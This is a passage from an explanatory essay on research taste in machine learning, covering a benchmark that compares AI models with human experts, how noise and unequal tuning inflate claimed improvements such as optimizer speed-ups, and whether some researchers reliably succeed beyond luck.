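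Multipliers also vary between tasks, often by orders of magnitude. That is why the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is so wide (1.15 to 4.37), and why the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 include 1. A researcher with excellent judgement about one kind of problem may be little help with another, and a single number for "taste" doesn't show that variation.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the human experts. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiments per attempt, against 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left too much out. Rejections used no GPU time, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. Every Researcher also had to write for a Claude model, which might favour other Claude models, although GPT-6 Astra's result is too close to the Claude models' results to show such an advantage.

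### A sudden acceleration, on one measure

Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn place the change at the release of GPT-5.2. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. Final scores, by contrast, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

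The two measures can diverge because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 at hour 20 and 1.0 at hour 40. A model that reaches 1.0 at hour 20 has a multiplier of 2, although its score is only 11% higher than the expert's at that hour. The flatter the expert's curve, the more compute a small lead in score saves.

This probably explains part of the acceleration. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, final scores roughly tripled and the multiplier rose about tenfold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, scores rose by about 60%, but the multiplier still rose eightfold. The multiplier is the right measure for a laboratory that wants to reach a known result with less compute, but the slower trend in final scores is at least as relevant if the laboratory wants a better result than anyone has had.

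### What the better researchers did differently

The benefit of longer thinking suggests that some of the skill lies in preparation. In a further test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, until it had produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other text or the experiment had ended. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed in advance what would make it abandon a run. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at the ordinary maximum setting, for 53% more money. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance, but it continues the rise seen across the lower settings.

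Researchers who can work out what each possible result would mean can use the time spent waiting for an experiment to plan the next one. Noam Brown's remark that machine learning researchers must wait for results before planning much further is therefore only partly right.

The human experts usually changed one thing per experiment, asked many questions about how a run was going and cancelled about five experiments per attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled anything except for bugs. The strongest experts also began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, which the model mostly didn't do. The models' lead in efficiency therefore doesn't extend to every part of judgement, and the best people still seem to be better at reading results.

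If accuracy at predicting scores is a guide, better forecasts of individual results account for only part of the models' progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the attempts on four tasks. For each prediction, the models saw the experiment's description and the earlier experiments from the same attempt, with their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error in units of the typical change from one score to the next in that attempt.

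Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.56. No forecaster could get below about 0.21, because repeating an experiment with a new seed changes its score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine more times each. The models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, so they can predict a useful part of an experiment's result but still have to run it to learn the rest.

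Forecasting error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier has recently doubled every three months. Small gains in forecasting could add up over twenty experiments, as the earlier shortlist calculations suggest, but models may also have become better at thinking of experiments worth running.

The successful attempts didn't rely on new inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contain a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the submissions was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts. Most submissions were tuned in attempts with a multiplier below 0.5, and most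 were composed in attempts above that.

The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the absence of inventions is as much evidence about 40-hour projects on one chip as it is about AI. On problems of this size, good judgement is mostly knowing which published methods work together and finding out quickly when they don't.

### When nobody supplies the score

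All eight tasks come with a clear score, but researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks with the scoring method and validation data hidden. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts they competed with had been able to see their own scores. But the models' behaviour makes a real effect plausible. Both built substitute tests in almost every attempt. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure also takes judgement, but the Researcher doesn't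 have to do this in the main version of *TasteVal*.

### Does this measure taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results, but their benchmark, *TasteVal*, tests only the last two. Picking problems is strategic taste, and the other two abilities are tactical taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post introducing another benchmark, compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. Problem selection, which *TasteVal* leaves out, is nearly all that Olah's narrower definition of taste covers.

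Models may be weaker at the part that *TasteVal* leaves out. They matched researchers' preferences poorly in the study by Baig and colleagues, although that study measured agreement, not success.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their results may overstate progress if problem choice improves more slowly than the skills they measure. When they use the trend to move forecasts of AI progress earlier, they have to assume that problem choice improves at least as fast as those skills.

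Another objection is that the definition credits anything that saves compute, so a researcher who remembers a useful recipe from a paper scores as well as one who works it out. Jaffe and Sherburn partly guard against this by writing new tasks whose solutions do not exist online and cannot simply be copied from similar problems. But some of the compute saved in *TasteVal* still comes from general knowledge of what tends to work, which other people used compute to learn. The large share of composed submissions suggests that this knowledge helps a lot.

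Scoring a task also usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and no task needs more than one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that this may make the models look more capable than they would on work at a leading laboratory. They rate their tasks as messier than those in an earlier METR benchmark, at 7.5 against about 3.7 on a 16-point list. But they assigned the scores themselves, and they say the features their tasks still lack are among the most important.

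They also say the models might do better than the results suggest, since little effort went into getting the best out of each one. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so spending more on the model's thinking or on better software around it might raise its multiplier further.

Judgement saves the most money when experiments are expensive, but the experiments in *TasteVal* cost little. Forty GPU hours cost $100 at the price that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, so nearly all the cost of an expert's attempt was salary. A single large pre-training run can cost far more than the researcher, and *TasteVal* can't test whether the researchers who do best with 40 hours on one chip would also do best with such runs.

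## Telling a real improvement from noise

Even random trial and error can make progress if the test reliably shows which changes help. But in machine learning, scores depend not only on how good the methods are but also on luck and how much work went into each method being compared, so a research group can easily keep changes that do nothing.

### How chance enters a result

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained the same transformer five times to measure how much scores vary by chance. The average loss (prediction error, so lower is better) was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Replacing the model's ReLU activation function with a smoother one, GELU, gave 2.179, well within that spread. SwiGLU, the function whose success Shazeer attributed to divine benevolence, gave 2.127, which is 11 standard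 deviations better. Five runs of each are plenty to tell these cases apart, but with one run of each, GELU could have looked slightly better or slightly worse than ReLU.

Unequal tuning can distort a comparison more than random seeds do. The inventor of a method may spend weeks finding good settings for it, then copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested experts on pairs of ideas) took a recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3 and changed only its learning rate. A model with 100 million parameters then trained up to twice as fast. Anyone who compared a carefully tuned but useless new method with the old recipe could have reported a doubling of speed. Running more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because every baseline run would use the same poor learning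 rate.

A test set can also become less reliable as a team reuses it. If the team scores 100 variants on the same held-out text and keeps the best, the winner will have scored well partly because it happens to suit that text. The team needs fresh data, such as the hidden set in *TasteVal*, to measure how much of the gain is real.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes once each, and none of them has any effect. If chance alone gives the loss a standard deviation of 0.005, as in the transformer above, the best change will still appear to lower the loss by about 0.009, because the best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean.

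Now suppose the changes do differ, with true effects centred on zero and a standard deviation that is also 0.005. Noise and true effects then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winner's measured gain is noise. The table shows the results the researcher can expect from different ways of allocating the runs.

| Plan | Runs | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
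|---|---|---|---|
| 20 changes, one run each | 20 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 20 changes, five runs each | 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 100 changes, one run each | 100 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 80 changes, one run each, then four more runs for the top five | 100 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

With 100 runs, testing 100 changes once each finds about as good a change as testing a few changes repeatedly. But the researcher who tested 100 changes will believe the top scorer is twice as good as it is. Noise of this size therefore interferes more with measuring an improvement than with finding one. The last plan does best because it repeats runs only for changes that might turn out to be the best.

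This assumes that the average change is harmless and that noise is no larger than the real differences. When the real differences are much smaller than the noise, as they often are in a mature field, luck mostly determines which change wins under any plan that runs each change once.

### How published changes to the transformer fared

Narang and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in one codebase and trained them all in the same way. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes (such as new activation functions), made the model larger or slower, or came from inventors who had worked in that same codebase. To rule out mistakes in their code, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct.

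But their method may have been unfair to the new designs, because they kept nearly all settings fixed at values that suited the baseline. They tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They also argue that a truly useful change should work without special settings. That is a reasonable standard for a busy engineer, but it will miss some good ideas.

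In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline scored 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%, a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Compared with that spread, seven changes made no detectable difference, six made the model worse and six seemed to make it better.

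A test that wrongly passes 5% of useless changes has a 62% chance of passing at least one out of 19 (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Zhao and colleagues made 19 comparisons, so they applied a standard correction, dividing the 5% threshold by 19, and only two gains survived. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

Even a count of two may be too high, because the correction treats a spread estimated from three runs as if it were exact, and HybridNorm had only one run at the smaller size. Softpick, the other method that survived the correction, had three runs. Comparing them directly with the baseline's runs gives a 0.5% probability that chance would produce so large a gap, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.26%.

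But strict tests also reject real improvements. Zhao and colleagues trained seven of the more promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run would have made all seven look better than they were. Still, the smallest gap is more than four times the spread they had measured at 1.2 billion parameters. The best of the seven was a combination whose gain had been within the noise at the smaller size.

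The choice of measure also matters. Replacing a standard part of the transformer's attention mechanism with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points. A group that looked only at loss might have kept the change.

### Optimizers that were supposed to halve training time

AdamW has been the usual optimizer for training language models for nearly a decade, and many researchers have announced faster replacements. Schmidt and colleagues checked such claims across deep learning more widely in 2021. According to Wen, Hall and colleagues' summary of that study, the best optimizer depended on the problem, and unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups.

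Wen, Hall and colleagues list ten newer optimizers, nine of which were claimed to give at least a twofold speed-up. They tested a partly overlapping set of ten against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss and repeated this until no change helped. They then worked out how much more training text AdamW would need to match each optimizer's loss.

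| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | Up to 1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| SOAP | 1.4× | Up to 1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters |

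The inventors of SOAP had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to the measured result. Sophia's inventors had also tuned the baseline's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison that stops early may pick the wrong one.

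Other careful tests disagree with theirs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS first at 720 million parameters. With small models and small batch sizes (the amount of text processed in each training step), a version of Muon did best in the shortest runs, but AdEMAMix did better than it in longer ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, and some to how the two groups tuned the larger models.

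Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, question whether the advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to adjust its settings for the large one. Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when each optimizer's settings were scaled by a rule derived for it. When Muon's settings were scaled by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

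Qiu and colleagues also explain why these estimates vary so much. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute. If the same conversion held for the transformer that Narang and colleagues trained, the variation of about 0.2% in its loss between random seeds would correspond to roughly 5% of compute, and a single pair of runs could hardly confirm a 10% speed-up.

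In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Their modification, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, raised the gain to 20–30%. It also beat AdamW on an 8-billion-parameter model, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice the earlier paper had criticised, so that comparison needs an independent test as much as the older claims did.

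Which optimizer is faster can also depend on whether you compare them after the same amount of data or the same amount of time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on very small models. Muon won every comparison when both had seen the same amount of data. But the standard version of Muon's own calculations took more than half of its training time, so AdamW was ahead on language models after equal time. Better code and larger models reduce that overhead, so the result is weak evidence about large training runs.

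Despite these tests, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still repeats the original figure, crediting Muon with roughly twice AdamW's efficiency. Muon seems to be a real improvement, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers have adopted it. But someone who took published speed-ups at face value would greatly overestimate how fast optimizers have improved.

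### Changes whose value depends on scale

A gain on a small model may grow, shrink or vanish as models get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this problem across a decade of research in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by removing known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time.

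Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the move from the LSTM to its successor, the transformer, they made it 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7 times. Improvements partly overlap, so multiplying separately measured gains overstates progress even if each measurement is right.

Gundlach and colleagues found the larger gains when they compared models at different scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to the transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7.

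Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, they are easiest to compare in doublings. The total is 11.7 doublings, and these two scale-dependent changes supply 10.4 of them, or 88%. All the smaller improvements in the reconstruction make up the rest.

That percentage relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the trends start at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations but have to reach about 10²². The two changes still supplied most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction. However, they acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have looked for, might narrow the gap. They also tested only a generic LSTM, not its many variants, but most of those variants had brought little benefit in a 2016 study by Greff and colleagues.

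If the figure is roughly right, small experiments are a poor guide to which changes matter most. A modern transformer is clearly better than an LSTM even at small scale, so a small test would have favoured it but greatly understated its value. The two rules for dividing compute, however, give similar results at the sizes where researchers developed the older one, so small tests could not have shown which was better. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do harm at small scale but help at large scale. A laboratory that drops every idea that fails a small test would never find such methods.

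A partial remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks. This takes more compute than a single test, and the optimizer results show that a gain may shrink because of the rule used to adjust the settings.

### What careful experimenters do

The study by Akhtar and colleagues is a good example of careful practice, though on a tiny scale. They tried 23 candidate settings each for Muon and AdamW, then trained the chosen versions with five seeds, using the same starting weights and data order for both optimizers. They fixed every choice before looking at the test set and tested each trained model on it only once. They also measured how much each optimizer depends on tuning. With one setting drawn at random, Muon's results were 13.7% worse than its best and AdamW's were 7.5% worse. With the best of ten settings, both optimizers came within 1% of their best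 results.

In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts measured run-to-run noise at the start and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own code as well as choosing the experiments, it was slightly more likely to pursue gains that were only noise in the validation score.

Yet the leading models matched or beat the experts overall. One likely reason is that the tasks had little noise, so testing more ideas once each could work as well as testing fewer ideas repeatedly. Testing each idea only once would do more harm where real gains are small compared with the noise, or where a false positive leads to an expensive training run.

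### False positives and judgement

Suppose that 2% of ideas are real improvements, and that a test passes 80% of these but also 5% of the useless ideas. Out of 1,000 ideas, 16 real improvements and 49 useless changes will pass, so about three-quarters of the apparent successes are false. The field would publish many gains but few that last, so its record would look much like the result of random trial and error, even if some researchers chose ideas well. Their real successes would be hard to tell from other people's lucky ones.

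When researchers choose better ideas, a larger share of their apparent successes are real. The earlier judge with an r of 0.3 raised the hit rate to 5.6%, which would make about half of the apparent successes real. A stricter test that passes only 1% of useless ideas would do more, making 62% of apparent successes real even at the original hit rate of 2%. It would need about 60% more runs per idea to keep the same chance of detecting real improvements. A group that chooses ideas poorly can therefore make up for it by testing them more strictly.

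Much of this checking takes little insight, since a program can repeat runs, tune both sides equally and apply a threshold. But the optimizer tests also required judgement about what could have gone wrong, which extra seeds could not have replaced. Wen, Hall and colleagues followed a thorough procedure, and Qiu and colleagues still reached a different conclusion because they suspected the rule for adjusting settings. Somebody also had to notice that Sophia's code did not shuffle its data properly.

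Developers of large models seem to have judged the evidence on new optimizers fairly well. Most kept AdamW through years of claims that another optimizer was twice as fast. When some switched, they chose Muon, one of the few alternatives whose advantage has held up in several independent tests. This may reflect caution as much as insight, since a laboratory that ignored every new optimizer would also have been right about most of them.

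## Whether some researchers reliably choose better

A few researchers are credited with several of the most important results in AI. Some people would have several successes by chance alone, but if these researchers choose ideas better than their colleagues do, they should keep succeeding more often than luck and resources can explain.

### What luck alone produces

Suppose 1,000 researchers are equally skilled. Each tests ten ideas, and each idea has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, so researchers average 0.5 hits each. The chance of getting exactly k hits is C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the ten ideas succeed.

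About 12 of the 1,000 will have three or more hits, which is at least six times the average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has four or more. These people would look exceptional to anyone who saw only their successes, as the best-scoring experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did.

Now suppose that 100 of the researchers really are better. Their hit rate is 14% and everyone else's is 4%, so the average is still 5%.

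| Hits in ten attempts | Researchers, if all are equally skilled | Researchers, if 100 are better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 599 | 620 |
| 1 | 315 | 285 |
| 2 | 75 | 73 |
| 3 or more | 12 | 21 |

The two columns look similar. In the second, 22 of the 100 better researchers have no hits, and about a quarter of the people with three or more hits are ordinary researchers who were lucky.

The two cases differ more clearly in the next ten attempts. If everyone is equally skilled, the 12 apparent stars will average 0.5 hits, like everybody else. If 100 researchers are better, the 21 apparent stars will average about 1.1. So we should check whether researchers' early records predict their later ones.

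### What scientists' careers show

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek, for example, won a Nobel Prize for his first paper. John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale made him retire.

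The random timing of scientists' best papers is evidence that they don't choose much better as they gain experience, or at least that any improvement doesn't show up in citations. It doesn't show whether some scientists choose better than others throughout their careers. A scientist with excellent judgement that never changed would show the same pattern as one who chose at random, because each of their papers would be equally likely to be their best.

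A second finding bears on that. If all papers drew their impact from the same distribution, scientists would differ only in luck and in how many papers they wrote. That assumption did not fit the data, because physicists differed too consistently in how well their papers were cited. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed this model:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Q is a fixed number for each scientist, and p is a new random draw for each paper from a distribution that everyone shares. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With equal luck, a paper by the first would receive nearly seven times as many citations as one by the third.

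Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances of the two parts add. The variance is 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p, so differences between people account for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in log impact. Differences between one person's papers account for the other 82%.

Both sides of the argument can use this result. Luck affects the success of any one paper far more than the author does. But over 20 papers, the variance of the average log p falls to 0.93/20, or about 0.05, while Q stays the same, so Q accounts for 82% of the differences between scientists' averages. Q was also stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and much better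 than ranking them by number of papers.

In the model, attempts and ability also reinforce each other. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to a physicist's expected best paper if their Q is 1.2, but more than 50 if it is 10. Similarly, in the selection formula, a larger pool of ideas is worth more to a better judge.

But Q does not measure judgement. Sinatra and colleagues imagine scientists picking projects at random and then improving them by a factor of Q, which is closer to good execution. The data would look the same if some scientists always picked better projects, or if some had better-known employers. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much Q depends on education or institution. The 82% is not all luck, because p covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including differences the author expected, such as that between a short note and an ambitious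 project.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 fields in science, film, music and books. The random part accounted for between 50.7% of the variation, in classical music and hip-hop, and 55.5%, in astronomy. In theoretical computer science, the closest of these fields to AI research, it was 51.7%. The person accounted for the other 48%, far more than the 18% among physicists in the earlier study, so the split seems to depend heavily on whose careers are in the data and how researchers analyse them.

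One famous success barely raises Q, because Q depends on the average over a career. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8, while Christopher Nolan has 1,719. But Janosov and colleagues measured a film's impact by how many people had rated it on IMDb, which probably favours recent films. A high Q can therefore reflect when someone worked as well as how good they were.

### Ability or momentum

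Simkin (2021), *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, produced similar patterns in a simulation in which nobody has any talent. In the simulation, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each and receive their first citations at random. They then copy citations from earlier papers, and are more likely to copy one if its author already has many citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If each paper's success were independent, this would happen only 0.2% of the time.

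The simulation shows that a few people can dominate a citation ranking without being better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that this happened in physics. Simkin also found that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest awards in mathematics, were among the most cited 1% of mathematicians. That is far more than the 1% expected by chance, although most winners were not in that group.

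Ability and momentum should leave different traces over time. If a person is simply better, two of their works should be similarly successful even when many others come between them. If one success only helps the next few along, the similarity should fade. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, looked for these traces in 14,091 careers in open-source software. They measured the impact of a contribution by how many other software packages came to depend on the project, then fitted this formula:

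correlation between works k places apart = A + B × ρᵏ

A is the permanent part. The second term is momentum, which shrinks as k grows because ρ is less than 1. In the main analysis, the permanent part made up about 19% of the total, just under the 20% that Ibrahim and Zaki had set in advance as the minimum for calling it a real personal factor. They had used estimates for some missing dependency data. When they left out the years with estimates, the permanent share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other.

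All 54 versions of Ibrahim and Zaki's analysis found some permanent factor, so people seem to differ, but the size of that factor is very uncertain. They interpret it as an advantage of position, which includes visibility as well as skill. The timing of a person's biggest success was close to random, as in physics.

The best works of artists, film directors and scientists also come closer together in their careers than chance would predict, according to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu et al., 2017). Shuffling the order of each person's works removed the clustering. People did not produce more during these streaks, so the extra success did not come from extra attempts. A follow-up, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), found that people tend to explore before a streak begins.

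Streaks make it harder to judge researchers by counting their successes. A researcher might try several directions, find a productive one and publish three important papers on it. That may reflect one good choice followed by two fairly obvious ones. Counting the papers as three independent successes would then exaggerate the evidence for judgement.

### Simonton and the number of attempts

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argues that people produce more great work mainly by producing more work. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* illustrates his claim with Thomas Edison, who failed to get about a third of the patents he sought. Most of the 1,093 he did get led to nothing. According to Simonton, the share of a person's works that succeed stays about the same throughout a career and doesn't depend on how productive the person is.

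This is often close to the trial-and-error view, but it requires only that prolific people have the same average hit rate as others, so individual rates can still differ. *Strict Equal Odds* describes a way to test the stronger claim that everyone has the same hit rate. If everyone does, the number of hits should vary between people by a predictable amount, and any extra variation means that some people have higher rates.

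In the earlier example, the variance in the number of hits is 0.475 if the researchers are equally skilled and 0.556 if 100 of them are better. A study of 1,000 researchers would probably detect that difference, but a study of 100 probably wouldn't, even though one in ten of them would be more than three times as good as the rest.

The physics data does not fit Simonton's rule perfectly. The figures that Sinatra and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.34 between log Q and the log of the number of papers, so prolific physicists tended to get more citations per paper. Early success may have brought them the resources to write more.

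### How far ahead the best AI researchers are

In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributors set roughly a third of the records, which would almost never happen if each record had gone to a random contributor. But the public list leaves out failed attempts, so a larger share of these two contributors' ideas may have worked, or they may have tried far more ideas.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares top researchers with typical ones by the value they get from each experiment they select. It uses the ratio to estimate how much AI systems with better research taste would speed up research.

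The group's working figure is that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher. Under the model's rough assumption, each standard deviation within the human range multiplies this value by the same factor, the cube root of 3.7 (about 1.55). A researcher two standard deviations above the median would therefore get 2.4 times as much as the median researcher.

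The group has survey answers from 12 people on how much better top researchers choose. By their estimates, taste rises about as steeply between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The median ratio of the two slopes was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100. This fits the assumption of equal steps, but the group puts little weight on it. Twelve opinions can't establish how large the gap is, and people who judge colleagues by their known successes may mistake luck for skill.

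As a rough comparison, the standard deviation of log Q in the physics data is √0.21, or 0.46, so a physicist three standard deviations above the median has about four times the median Q. That is close to 3.7, but Q also includes execution and reputation, so the gap in choosing alone could be much smaller.

A ratio of 3.7 is also possible under the earlier arithmetic. When a group tested the best-ranked tenth of its ideas, a judge with an r of 0.6 raised the hit rate from 2% to about 11.5%. That would be 3.7 times the median researcher's hit rate if the median researcher's r were only about 0.1. So if the figure is right, either typical researchers choose barely better than chance or the best have very good foresight.

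### What superstar pay can tell us

Salaries suggest a larger gap. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at leading laboratories earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Some of them may have unusually good judgement about experiments. They may even succeed with many ambitious changes in a single training run, where others would need to test each change separately.

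But a tenfold difference in pay doesn't require a tenfold difference in ability. Epoch AI applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's explanation of superstar earnings. Small differences in quality lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace that person. A popular AI model has hundreds of millions of users, and one researcher's improvement benefits all of them. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute would gain about $100 million from someone who made that spending 1% more productive.

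Limited compute makes it harder for a laboratory to make up for less skilled researchers by hiring more of them. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn the same two things. The superstar may therefore be worth far more than 1.5 times the salary, despite being only 1.5 times as good.

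Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run. A company that hires one may save the cost of repeating those experiments, whether or not the researcher chooses well in future. Many also manage teams, so their pay partly reflects what they help other people achieve. Companies that see themselves in a race may pay a great deal for even a slight advantage.

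Employers have some evidence that outsiders lack, because they see researchers' failures as well as their successes. Their willingness to pay so much suggests they believe good researchers are hard to replace. But Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, and notes that the laboratories may misjudge how much it matters.

### Other reasons for repeated success

More compute can make an ordinary researcher look exceptional by allowing more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of three or more successes is 1.2% with ten attempts and 19% with 30. A researcher with three times the compute is therefore 16 times as likely to have such a record, even with no better judgement.

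Good colleagues help too, partly by passing on what has already failed. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a physicist's Q. A single brilliant collaborator is therefore unlikely to explain a high Q, but a strong department or laboratory still could.

Well-known researchers may also get first choice of projects. Suppose a small test passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If 5% of all ideas are good, about 17% of those that pass will be good. A senior researcher who joins only projects that have passed would then have more than three times the usual success rate, but any judgement involved would be that of the people who designed the test.

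Finally, credit and resources go to people who already have them, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) in which applicants who narrowly won a research grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, although the two groups' applications had been almost equally good. If laboratories hand out compute in the same way, one lucky result can bring a researcher more experiments, which will produce more successes.

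Differences in resources are difficult to correct for, because laboratories may give compute and good colleagues to people who have chosen well before. If so, comparing only researchers with equal resources would remove part of the effect of good judgement, while ignoring resources would overstate that effect.

### A record that could settle the question

To separate judgement from the other explanations, a laboratory could have its researchers write down what they expect before each experiment and keep every result.

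1. Several researchers independently predict how each idea will score and how likely it is to beat the baseline by a stated margin. They date the predictions and can't change them later.
2. Everyone predicts the same ideas, including other people's. Nobody can then look accurate by predicting only easy cases, and differences in compute between the forecasters don't matter.
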